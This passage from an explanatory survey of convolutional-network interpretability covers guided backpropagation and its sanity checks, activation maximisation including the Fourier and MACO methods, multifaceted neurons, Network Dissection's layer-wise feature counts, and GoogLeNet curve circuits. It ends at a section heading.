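Apart from the treatment of ReLU, these steps compute a gradient. An ordinary gradient passes through a ReLU only if the neuron was active in the forward pass. The deconvnet lets through only positive signals from above, whether or not the neuron was active. Springenberg and colleagues proposed guided backpropagation, which combines the two conditions. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as masking out any unit with a negative value in either the forward or the backward pass.

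The table shows what happens at four neurons under each rule.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum before ReLU, forward pass | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal arriving from above | −1 | 4 | 5 | −3 |
| Passed down by the gradient | −1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Passed down by the deconvnet | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Passed down by guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A negative signal from above belongs to a neuron whose activity lowers the activation under study. Dropping these signals gives a cleaner picture but removes information about inhibition.

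In Springenberg and colleagues' network, guided backpropagation gave much sharper pictures than the deconvnet, which failed completely without stored pooling positions. To obtain those positions, the researchers replaced the network's strides with max pooling after training, which may have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage. But guided backpropagation also gave cleaner pictures in a standard network trained with max pooling.

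### How much of the projection is just the image?

The sharp detail in a picture may come from the input photograph rather than from what the neuron responds to. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that guided backpropagation approximately recovers the input image even from a network with random weights, if the network has enough filters.

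This happens because ReLU keeps only the filters whose weighted sum with an image patch is positive. With a large number of random filters, those that remain point in many directions, but each points partly in the direction of the patch. Guided backpropagation adds them up with multipliers that are positive or zero, so the parts perpendicular to the patch cancel and a faint copy of the patch remains. Doing this for all patches reproduces the image, whichever output the researcher started from.

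An ordinary gradient has equally many positive and negative multipliers, so in a random network the filters cancel and leave noise. The deconvnet has only positive multipliers, but it also produces noise because it doesn't select filters by their forward activity. With max pooling, the deconvnet recovers the image, as guided backpropagation does. The stored positions of the maxima mostly belong to active neurons, so they select filters as ReLU does in guided backpropagation.

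Nie and colleagues confirmed this in a VGG-16 with random weights, where guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both reproduced the fine details of a photograph of a cat. In a trained VGG-16, they compared the pictures for two randomly chosen classes over 10,000 photographs. The pictures differed much less with these two methods than with the gradient. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The gradient picture changed considerably, but the other two hardly did.

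In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 with random ones, block by block, from the output down to the input. The gradient pictures changed, but the guided backpropagation pictures stayed the same however much of the network was random. The guided backpropagation pictures closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image-processing tool that uses no neural network. In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on digits with random labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant, which someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken for a sensible explanation.

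*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome of such tests depends on the images. It uses images with two objects, only one of which determines the label. For a trained network, both guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient highlighted the relevant object, and the pictures differed visibly from those for a random network. If an image contained only one object, a picture of its edges would probably look right whether or not the network was trained.

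The objection is serious, but these projections still have some value. Most of the tests examined class scores at the output, not hidden neurons. A convolutional neuron's projection can't copy anything from outside the neuron's receptive field. Within that field, projections also seem to show the location of features fairly reliably, since Fu's guided-backpropagation maps matched those he made by covering parts of images. Zeiler and Fergus likewise found that covering the region shown in a projection sharply reduced the channel's activity.

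Training also affects the pictures, at least in VGG-16. As Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into more of the convolutional layers, guided backpropagation left out more of the image, so the trained layers determine which patches remain. Adebayo and colleagues saw no such effect in Inception v3, which suggests that the effect depends on the network or on how one measures similarity.

Projections from fully connected layers are harder to defend. Nie and colleagues found that two neurons in the first such layer of VGG-16 had very similar weight distributions. They concluded that the projections of any two neurons in that layer would be almost the same, in which case a projection can't show what a particular neuron responds to.

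Much of the evidence from top-activating examples comes from which images are selected. If the nine patches that activate a channel most all show dog faces, the channel responds to something that occurs with dog faces, even if the projections only copy the patches. Researchers can also use the projection to guess which part of each patch matters, then test the guess by covering that part.

### Computing the input that activates a neuron most

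Activation maximisation doesn't need a photograph. It searches all possible inputs for the one that gives the neuron its highest activation, minus a penalty for images that don't look natural:

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation for the image x, R(x) is the penalty and λ sets the penalty's strength. The search usually starts from random noise and uses gradient ascent, which at each step changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the bracketed quantity. This is similar to training, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the image changes.

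*Feature Visualization* credits the idea to a 2009 report by Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent. They used very little regularisation, which means penalties and other restrictions of this kind. Zeiler and Fergus objected that the method needs a carefully chosen starting point and that a single best image doesn't show how much the image can vary and still activate the neuron.

A toy example with four inputs shows both problems. One neuron computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and another computes h₂ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄). Each responds to a small edge in its own half of the input. A neuron in the next layer could combine the two by adding their activations or by taking the larger one. We restrict the search to input vectors of length 1, because otherwise we could raise the activations without limit by increasing the contrast.

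| Input of length 1 | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | max(h₁, h₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For h₁ + h₂, the gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1) when both neurons are active, so the best input is (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, which contains both edges. Either edge alone produces 71 percent of the maximum. The picture of the best input is correct, but someone who saw only that picture might conclude that the neuron needs both edges.

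A neuron that computes max(h₁, h₂) has two best inputs, each containing only one edge. If h₁ is larger at the start, the gradient is (1, −1, 0, 0). Each step strengthens the first edge, and rescaling the input to length 1 shrinks the second until it disappears. The picture then shows only one of the two edges the neuron responds to. If both h₁ and h₂ are zero at the start, the gradient is zero and the input never changes.

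In a real network, researchers must also choose whether to maximise one neuron, a whole channel, a layer or a class. For classes, *Feature Visualization* recommends maximising the raw score instead of the probability, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the scores of the other classes.

### Why the search finds noise

Without a penalty, the result usually looks like noise to a person, even though it activates the neuron strongly. This is partly because there are so many possible images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If a neuron computed a plain weighted sum of them, nudging each number in the direction of its weight would increase the sum slightly. Together, these nudges could increase it a great deal, though no pixel would change much and no shape would appear.

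*Feature Visualization* suggests a second cause, though it notes that nobody fully understands the effect. Strides and pooling create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, like those Kim and colleagues found in effective receptive fields. Gradient ascent adds these patterns to the image at every step.

One remedy is to reduce fine detail, either by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels (a measure called total variation) or by blurring the image at each step. This also suppresses real edges, which is a particular drawback when trying to locate a network's edge neurons.

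Another remedy, jitter, randomly shifts the image by a few pixels before each step. Noise that depends on exact alignment with the network's strides then no longer activates the neuron, but a larger shape still does. Small random rotations and changes of scale have a similar effect.

The most important technical contribution of *Feature Visualization* was to have the search adjust waves instead of pixels. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations of brightness to fine stripes. The search adjusts a number z for each wave, and the image contains that wave with strength wz, where the fixed factor w is larger for broad waves. If g is the gradient with respect to a wave's strength, the gradient with respect to z is wg, so a step of plain gradient ascent changes the strength in proportion to w²g. For the same g, a wave with ten times the factor changes a hundred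 times as fast, so broad shapes appear early and fine noise builds up slowly.

This doesn't rule out any image, so in principle the best input is the same as before. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the change only speeds up the search or also changes the result. The article's pictures combine the change with random transformations. Each of 2,560 steps shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

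Other researchers have used learned image priors. They train a second network, the generator, to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic image, and then search for the list whose image activates the neuron most. These pictures look the most like photographs, but it is hard to tell which details come from the neuron and which from the generator. This is a serious weakness when judging whether a feature is simple or complex, because a generator trained on photographs of dogs might produce a whole dog for a neuron that responds only to fur.

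### Fixing the amount of fine detail

The Fourier method worked well on networks such as VGG but not on many later ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as patches linked by attention. On average, these pictures contained far more fine detail than photographs do, but those made from VGG did not.

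Their solution, MACO, relies on the fact that each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and searches only for the best phases:

φ* = arg max E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))))]

Here r stands for the fixed magnitudes, φ for the phases and F⁻¹ for the step that turns waves back into an image. E is an average over random transformations τ, which crop the image and add noise. The formula has no penalty or λ because the image can't contain more fine detail than an average photograph. Fel and colleagues kept the phases free because people recognise objects mainly by phase.

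The methods were compared by making 500 class pictures for each of several networks and testing them on six other classifiers. VGG16 recognised the intended class in 90 percent of the MACO pictures made for a ResNet, compared with 20 percent of the Fourier pictures. For a vision transformer, the figures were 50 and 30 percent. This suggests that MACO pictures contain features that other networks also use to recognise the class.

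A more natural picture doesn't necessarily activate a neuron more strongly, though. When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's random crops and noise, along with a mask that hides unimportant areas, the average class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the pictures looked less like real members of the class. They acknowledge that some informative pictures may have to depart from the statistics of photographs. For example, the best input for a neuron that responds to even, fine stripes is a single wave, but MACO has to include all the other waves at their usual strength. The method therefore seems better suited to neurons in late layers than to those in early ones.

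MACO was still in use in 2025. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents it as modern feature visualisation, and Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) use it in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* to help describe a classifier's decisions in words. They pick the six neurons that contribute most to a decision and compute one image that maximises the sum of their activations. As with h₁ + h₂, such an image can mix patterns that each activate only some of the neurons.

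Yamauchi and colleagues then tested whether these images preserved the features behind the original decision. A ResNet-50 scored 0.92 out of 1 on their accuracy measure, but a vision transformer scored only 0.11. When they visualised items from a sparse autoencoder instead of the transformer's neurons, its score rose to 0.99. The same change lowered the ResNet's score to 0.83. The transformer's low score therefore seems to come from visualising neurons, not from MACO.

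### Neurons with several preferred patterns

Many late neurons behave somewhat like max(h₁, h₂), in that different patterns can each activate them. A neuron for the class "bell pepper" has to respond to both red and green peppers, but the image that activates it most may show only one colour. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) call such neurons multifaceted and make a separate picture of each type of image, or facet, that activates them.

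Their method changes only the starting point of the search. For a class neuron, they take the roughly 1,300 training images of the class and record the activations of all 4,096 neurons in a late layer for each image. They reduce these activations to two dimensions, so that similar images lie close together, and divide the images into ten clusters. They average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and start activation maximisation from each blurry average. In the toy example, starting once from an input with mostly the first edge and once from an input with mostly the second would reveal both.

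The pictures for "movie theater" included rows of seats seen from inside and the front of a building at night. Those for "bell pepper" included single red peppers, groups of peppers and green peppers on the plant. Nguyen and colleagues also started searches from blends of two photographs from different clusters. The result usually resembled one facet rather than a mixture, as expected for max(h₁, h₂). There were exceptions, such as blends of a stuffed pepper and a cut-open one that turned into a whole pepper, perhaps because whole peppers are much more common in the training images.

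For each hidden neuron, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated it most. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed first in rotation, pose and colour, then, in deeper layers, in the number of objects, and finally in the kind of object. If this holds generally, a single picture describes an early neuron fairly completely but describes neurons less well the deeper they are. The evidence is limited because the researchers picked the published examples by hand to show diversity.

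The researcher also chooses the number of facets. If the method is set to produce ten pictures, it produces ten, whether the neuron has two facets or fifty. In the fully connected layers, some searches that began with completely different images, such as a photocopier and a truck, ended in the same yellow dog. Other pictures combined several things. One looked like a mixture of a turtle and a scuba diver, and the images that most activated that neuron also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues could not determine whether the neuron responded to the general idea of "something underwater" or to several unrelated things.

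*Feature Visualization* finds facets by computing several pictures at once, with a term in the objective that favors differences between them, so it doesn't need to cluster images. To measure similarity, it records which channels in a layer tend to be active at the same positions in each picture, and compares these records between pictures. The added term has side effects, such as eyes that appear for no good reason, so the article checks the results against top-activating examples.

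For one neuron in the middle of GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the ordinary search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. A search for more varied pictures produced some without eyes and one that curved upwards, but they all had the texture of fur. The top-activating examples also fitted a response to texture, and even included a spoon with a similar colour and texture to fur. The single picture would have suggested that the neuron detects part of an object, but it mostly responds to a texture.

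## In which layers do edges, textures, parts and objects appear?

Researchers can put a neuron in the wrong category if they judge it from a single picture, as with the GoogLeNet neuron that seemed to detect dogs' heads but mostly responded to fur. To find out what a layer contains, they need to look at many of its neurons and sort them consistently. They have done this by eye, with crowd workers, and with automatic scores.

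### Zeiler and Fergus's five layers

Zeiler and Fergus trained a network similar to AlexNet on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They chose channels at random from layers 2 to 5 and projected each channel's strongest activations back to the pixels.

In layer 2, the channels responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 channels responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to text. Layer 4 was more class-specific, with channels for dog faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 had channels for whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in a wide range of poses.

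This is almost exactly the standard answer. But Zeiler and Fergus described only a few examples from each layer and did not count how many channels fitted each description. The layer 5 channel that responded to grass in the background, for example, did not fit the description of its layer.

They also tested how a whole layer, rather than a single channel, responds to the parts of an object. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part, such as the left eye, in each. They recorded whether this raised or lowered the activation of each neuron in a layer, then compared the signs of these changes between photographs. If the layer responds consistently to left eyes, the signs should mostly agree.

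In layer 5, the average disagreement was 0.067 to 0.079 for the eyes and nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen regions. In layer 7, the second fully connected layer, it was about 0.07 for the eyes and nose and 0.073 for random regions. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers may be more involved in distinguishing dog breeds. The comparison used only five photographs, but it suggests that information about parts is clearer in layer 5 than nearer the output.

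### The GoogLeNet sequence

The opening figure of *Feature Visualization* is the most familiar version of the sequence from edges to objects. Koop (2021) reproduces it in his lecture slides, *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*. The figure shows channels from GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which has three ordinary convolutional layers (conv2d0 to conv2d2) followed by nine blocks of parallel convolutions (mixed3a to mixed5b). It gives some of these layers a one-word label. The paper's appendix shows every channel from mixed3a onwards, with short comments on each block.

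| Layer | Label in the figure | Examples and comments in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Edges | Not covered |
| mixed3a | Textures | Textures in a small area |
| mixed3b | None | More complex textures, still very local |
| mixed4a | Patterns | Bookshelves, dog eyes, text, birds |
| mixed4b | Parts | Architecture, trees, billiard balls |
| mixed4c | Parts | Palm trees, wheels, dogs on leads, houses |
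| mixed4d | Objects | Dog snouts, primates, snake heads, restaurant dishes |
| mixed4e | Objects | Turtle shells, cat fur, sombreros, ice cream and bread |
| mixed5a | None | Candles, balls, brass instruments, traffic lights |
| mixed5b | None | Mostly collages that make little sense |

The examples become more complex with depth, but they don't fit the labels very well. Dog eyes appear among the patterns, although they are parts. Trees and houses appear among the parts, and snouts and cat fur among the objects. According to the appendix, mixed4e still has texture detectors, but for more complex textures such as bread and cauliflower.

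The figure also stops before the last two blocks. According to the appendix, neurons in mixed5b no longer seem to correspond to particularly meaningful ideas, though viewers can sometimes identify a subject with the help of varied pictures and dataset examples. The problem could therefore lie in the pictures rather than the neurons. Even so, the pictures of this network don't match the usual account, in which features become clearer objects all the way to the output.

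The early layers are also more varied than the labels suggest. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted all 1,056 channels in the first five layers into families, using feature visualisations, dataset examples and the weights between layers. Most channels in conv2d0 are colour-contrast detectors or Gabor filters, which respond to edges of a particular orientation. In conv2d1, some channels respond to an edge regardless of its exact position or which side is darker, much like Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells. About a quarter of the channels in conv2d2 respond most strongly to a single longer line, and others respond to corners, tiny curves and textures.

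The figure's label for mixed3a is "textures", but Olah and colleagues also found curves, small circles, triangles and eyes there. They write that mixed3b "straddles two levels of abstraction", because it has detectors for object boundaries and small heads as well as simple colour detectors. Many of its other channels have no simple description. Some seem to respond to certain animal body parts but also to many other things. Olah and colleagues call their channel families ad hoc and say that they examined some channels for only a few minutes, so the exact share of channels in each family matters less than the variety.

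Different objects can also appear at different depths. Hohman and colleagues traced which channels in the same network matter most for each class. For the tench, a yellow-brown fish, the earlier blocks had many detectors for fingers, hands and people, because most of the training photographs of tench show a person holding the fish. Those blocks had no detectors for fish, and the first ones for fish bodies and scales appeared in mixed4d. For the lionfish, which people avoid holding because of its venomous spines, the network relied on stripes and quills, and a channel for orange fish in water appeared only in the final layers.

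Hohman and colleagues also found five channels in mixed3a and mixed3b that were strongly active whatever the image showed. One responded to the frame of the image. These channels don't fit into a sequence from edges to objects.

### Asking people to label neurons

To reduce the influence of their own expectations, Zhou and colleagues had crowd workers label the neurons of their object network and their scene network. For each neuron, a worker saw the 60 images that activated it most, cut down to the regions that mattered. The worker named what the images had in common, marked those that didn't fit, and assigned the name to one of six levels:

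1. Simple elements and colours, such as horizontal lines or blue.
2. Materials and textures, such as wood or a square grid.
3. Regions and surfaces, such as road or grass.
4. Object parts, such as a head or a leg.
5. Objects, such as a car or a person.
6. Scenes, such as a kitchen or a corridor.

To catch careless workers, Zhou and colleagues mixed in three images that didn't activate the neuron and accepted an answer only if the worker had rejected all three. A neuron's precision was the percentage of its 60 images that fitted the worker's description. Zhou and colleagues analysed only neurons with a precision above 75 percent, which was about 60 percent of the neurons in each layer.

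In both networks, simple elements and colours were more common in pool1 and pool2, and objects and scenes were more common in conv4 and pool5. The object network had more neurons for object parts than the scene network, with the highest share around conv4. However, about 40 percent of the neurons in each layer had no description that fitted their images well enough, so the results don't show which of the six levels those neurons belong to.

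### Scoring channels against labelled images

Crowd workers are too slow for networks with thousands of channels, so *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a score that a computer can calculate for any convolutional channel using only its activations. Its dataset, Broden, combines several collections of labelled photographs and covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to the whole image. A pixel can have several labels. For instance, one on a black cat's leg counts as "black", "leg" and "cat".

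The method then takes four steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the channel's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that the activations exceed at only 0.5 percent of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map of activations to the size of the image and mark the area above the threshold. This area is the channel's mask, M.
4. Compare the mask with the area L that has a particular label, and calculate

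IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the mask and the label overlap, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Both areas are summed over all the images that have labels of the same category. A channel counts as a detector if its highest IoU is above 0.04, and it gets the label with that score.

This threshold is low. If the mask and the label cover equal areas, a channel can pass with only about 8 percent of its mask on the labelled area. But concepts that cover many pixels are hard to match because the mask is so small. If a colour covers 12.5 percent of all pixels, a channel whose mask lies entirely on that colour has an IoU of 0.005/0.125, or 0.04, and just fails. The number of detectors therefore depends on the threshold, though Bau and colleagues report that the ranking of networks stayed the same when they changed it.

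*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, gives the clearest figures on the mix of features. Zhou, Bau and colleagues compared the automatic labels with descriptions written by people, and counted a channel as interpretable if raters agreed that a written description fitted it. The table gives the counts for an AlexNet trained on Places, sorted by type of concept.

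| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Not interpretable | 39 | 130 | 137 | 126 | 62 |
| All channels | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |

Colours and textures make up 96 percent of the interpretable channels in conv1 but only 18 percent in conv5, while the share of objects rises from 4 to 59 percent. This strongly supports a shift from simple to complex features, but the shift is in proportions, and most kinds of feature appear in several layers. Conv4 has more texture channels than any other layer, and conv5 still has 35 channels for colours or textures. In conv2, about half of all channels are not interpretable.

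Parts also don't form a separate layer before objects, at least in this network. They first appear in conv3, where objects already outnumber them by 109 to 13, and they remain rare in conv4 and conv5.

The few object channels in the early layers may be mislabeled, since a conv1 channel covers a patch too small to show most objects. Raters accepted the written descriptions of object channels 50 percent of the time in conv1 and 68 percent in conv2, but 90 percent in conv5.

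The automatic labels are less reliable than the written ones, especially in early layers. Raters accepted 37 percent of them in conv1 and 71 percent in conv5, compared with 82 and 91 percent for the written descriptions. One reason is that Broden has no category for edges or lines, so an edge detector can only get the label of something that tends to contain such edges. For example, people described one conv4 channel as "horizontal lines", but the method labelled it "crosswalk".

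Olah and colleagues make a similar criticism. In mixed3b, they found apparent curve, boundary and eye detectors that Network Dissection had weakly matched to other concepts, often objects that such an early layer is unlikely to detect. The best match for one channel was "cat", but the channel seemed to respond to whiskers pointing left. Such errors make early layers appear to detect more complex features than they do, so they would understate the shift from simple to complex features with depth.

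### Selectivity for colours and classes

Another approach is to score every channel for one property at a time. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) did this for colour and class in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, using VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.

A channel's colour index is based on an average of up to 100 of the image patches that activated it most, weighted by activation. If the patches share a colour at the same place, the average keeps that colour, and otherwise it turns greyish. The index is the angle between the main direction in which the average's colours vary and the black-to-white axis, divided by 90 degrees. An average that varies only in brightness scores 0, and one that varies only in colour scores 1.

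The class index uses the ImageNet labels of the same images:

γ = (N − M)/(N − 1)

Here N is the number of images and M is the number of different classes among them. For 100 images, γ is 1 if they all belong to one class and 0 if each belongs to a different class. With 40 classes, γ is 60/99, or about 0.61.

About 40 percent of the channels in conv1 were selective for colour, compared with 30 percent in conv2 and around 20 percent in the deeper layers. Class selectivity increased with depth. Rafegas and colleagues found almost none in the first two layers, but about 5 percent of channels in conv3 were quite selective, and more than half of those in conv5 scored above 0.6. About a fifth of conv5 channels had top images from fewer than 20 of the 1,000 classes. Two related networks gave similar results.

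The two trends fit the standard answer, but colour never disappears. One conv4 channel, for example, responded to red mushrooms. The network's decisions also depend heavily on colour. When Rafegas and colleagues converted test photographs to greyscale, its error rate rose from 27.5 to 51.1 percent.

The class index measures how closely a channel follows the network's training labels, which isn't quite the same as the complexity of what it detects. Rafegas and colleagues found a channel in conv2 that was highly selective for digital clocks, but its receptive field is only 27 pixels wide, so it could be responding to a detail that is common on digital clocks and rare elsewhere, not to a whole clock. A channel that detects something as complex as a wheel could have a low index, because it would respond to cars, bicycles and carts.

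### How the training task changes the mix

Where features appear depends on more than depth, since two networks with the same layers can have different features at the same depth. The object and scene networks that Zhou and colleagues studied in 2014 have identical layers, but only their early layers respond most to similar images. In the later layers, the object network responds most to pictures of objects and the scene network to pictures of scenes.

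The scene network has more neurons for individual objects than the object network does, even though it was trained without object labels. Zhou and colleagues found a likely reason by removing labelled objects from photographs one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the score of the correct scene least, until the network no longer recognised the scene. The last correctly classified version still contained the bed in 87 percent of bedrooms, a bookcase in 96 percent of bookstores and a painting in 81 percent of art galleries. Objects are parts of scenes, so detecting them helps a network classify scenes. Wheels and heads are more useful for classifying objects, which would explain why the object network has more neurons for parts.

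Training without labels changes the result much more. Zhou, Bau and colleagues examined 12 self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks whose answers come with the data, such as restoring the colours of a greyscale photograph or putting the pieces of an image back in order. Nearly all used AlexNet or a similar architecture. They had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors in conv5. The network that restored colours had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour images as input. By contrast, many object detectors appeared in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to write captions for photographs.

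The standard answer applies much better to networks that learn to name objects or scenes than to deep networks in general. A late layer full of textures would count against the answer if it were meant to apply to every deep network.

Further training can replace complex features with simple ones. He and Pugeault (2017), in *Deep saliency*, took a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet, retrained it to predict which parts of an image attract people's gaze, and compared pictures of its neurons before and after. The patterns in the first three pooling layers barely changed, but those in the fourth and fifth became variations on a centre-surround pattern, in which a spot contrasts with the area around it. Psychologists had proposed simple features of this sort to explain what attracts attention.

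The pictures warrant some caution because He and Pugeault made them without an input image. Springenberg and colleagues got no sharp structure for higher layers with that approach. When He and Pugeault used one of the patterns as an input, it activated the intended neuron but activated some others more strongly. Still, they used the same method before and after retraining, so the method alone can't explain the difference.

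Retraining for a more similar task has milder effects. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained an ImageNet AlexNet on Places, 139 of the 256 channels in conv5 kept their concept. Of the 117 that changed, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with similar colours. A channel for white dogs became one for waterfalls, and two other dog channels became channels for horses and cows.

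The random starting weights seem to matter less than the task. Bau and colleagues trained the Places network three more times from different random weights and found similar numbers of detectors in conv5 each time. Training without dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

### When the features appear during training

Lower layers also settle earlier in training than upper layers. Zeiler and Fergus made pictures of randomly chosen channels at eight points in training, from the first epoch (one pass through the training images) to the 64th. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, while the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50.

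Bau and colleagues saw the first object and part detectors in conv5 of their Places network much earlier, after about 10,000 training steps. At 256 images per step, this is 2.56 million images, or slightly more than one epoch. The two results are compatible because the number of detectors kept changing after the first ones appeared, and the networks and datasets were different. But the second result shows that a late layer can start to detect objects long before it settles.

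Bau and colleagues looked for a general progression from texture detector to object detector among the channels of conv5, a late layer, and did not find one. Individual channels did change what they detected. In the longer study, one channel detected roads before cars, and another detected roads before airplanes. Roads often appear next to cars and airplanes but are not simpler versions of them.

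### Deeper convolutional networks

Among the designs in these studies, which date from 2012 to 2016, the trend holds for deeper networks as well as for AlexNet. Zhou, Bau and colleagues applied Network Dissection to several layers of VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all trained on Places, and found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of each. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet-152 had detectors for the largest number of distinct concepts and AlexNet for the smallest, but VGG-16 covered the most concepts per channel.

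## Are complex features built from the simpler ones before them?

Finding more object detectors in higher layers doesn't show what those detectors are made of. Each layer computes its activations from the layers below, so a dog-head neuron must depend on earlier neurons. It could combine detectors for eyes, a snout and fur, or it could add up small contributions from hundreds of channels with no clear meaning, like the half of conv2 that raters could not interpret in the AlexNet trained on Places. A picture of the dog-head neuron might look the same in both cases.

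A neuron could also take input from the right parts but respond the same way however they are arranged. Suppose a layer has detectors for three short strokes: rising (/), level (–) and falling (\\). An arch has a rising stroke on the left, a level one in the middle and a falling one on the right. An arch neuron could have a weight of +1 on the detector for each stroke at its position in the arch, and −1 on the falling detector at the left and the rising detector at the right. An arch gives a sum of 3, and a level line gives 1. A valley, which is an arch with its outer strokes swapped, gives −1, which ReLU turns into 0. If the neuron instead had a weight of +1 on every detector at every position, all three shapes would give 3.

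To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to read the weights or intervene on the network.

### Reading the weights between two channels

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) searched GoogLeNet for "circuits", meaning sets of features and the weights that connect them. A 5-by-5 filter between two channels has 25 weights, one for each relative position, which researchers can display as a small grid.

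Many of GoogLeNet's channels have an extra step in between. A convolution one position wide first combines the earlier channels into a smaller number of intermediate ones, and the 5-by-5 filter works on those. Olah and colleagues multiply the two steps together:

W(i, p) = Σ u(i, j) · v(j, p)

Here u(i, j) is the weight from earlier channel i to intermediate channel j, v(j, p) is the weight from channel j at position p to the later neuron, and the sum runs over all intermediate channels. If an earlier channel connects to two intermediate channels with weights 2 and −1, and those connect to the later neuron with weights 3 and 1, the combined weight is 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. The formula is an approximation because it leaves out the ReLU between the two steps.

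A large weight matters little if the earlier channel is rarely active. To find what activates a neuron in a particular image, researchers multiply each weight by the activation it acts on. If we ignore the intermediate ReLU, these products plus the bias equal the neuron's value before its activation function.

### From lines to curves

The most thoroughly studied circuit leads to ten channels in mixed3b that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues found that these channels get their input mainly from line detectors and from smaller, less selective curve detectors in earlier layers.

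The weights are arranged as in the arch example. Between an early curve detector and a later one with the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. The later neuron therefore responds most when short pieces of curve with the right orientation lie all along a longer curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation from one curve channel to the next, which would be very unlikely if the inputs were mixed by accident.

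Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, tested whether the ten channels really respond to curves. When they drew artificial curves, some produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, and changes in colour or brightness made little difference. When they gradually rotated photographs that activated one channel, its activation faded and that of the channel for the next orientation rose. (The ten channels leave gaps in the range of orientations, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) uses sparse autoencoders to recover the missing detectors.)

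Many of the images that most activated one of these channels, number 379, showed clocks. To check whether it was a clock detector, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied weights by activations and found that the input came from the curves in these images. One of them also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations. Strong activations nearly always meant a curve, but strong activations are rare. When the researchers weighted each image by how much it activated the channel, clear and imperfect curves accounted for only 55 percent of the total. They attributed the rest to noise and to curves too faint for the sorter to see, and some of the images did turn out to contain faint curves.

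In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the same group built curve detectors without training, setting about 50,000 weights by hand according to the scheme they had worked out. Over a range of radii and orientations, the hand-built neurons responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did. This is good evidence that the scheme is sufficient to detect curves, but it doesn't prove that the trained network uses nothing else. Unlike the original, the hand-built version could not cope with different colours and textures. The original also has many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues do not understand.

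Switching off the early curve detectors would add little to this evidence about the layer directly above, because the weights already determine how much the summed input to each neuron there would fall. Interventions are more informative across several layers, where a feature may affect the output through more than one path.

### From wheels and windows to a car

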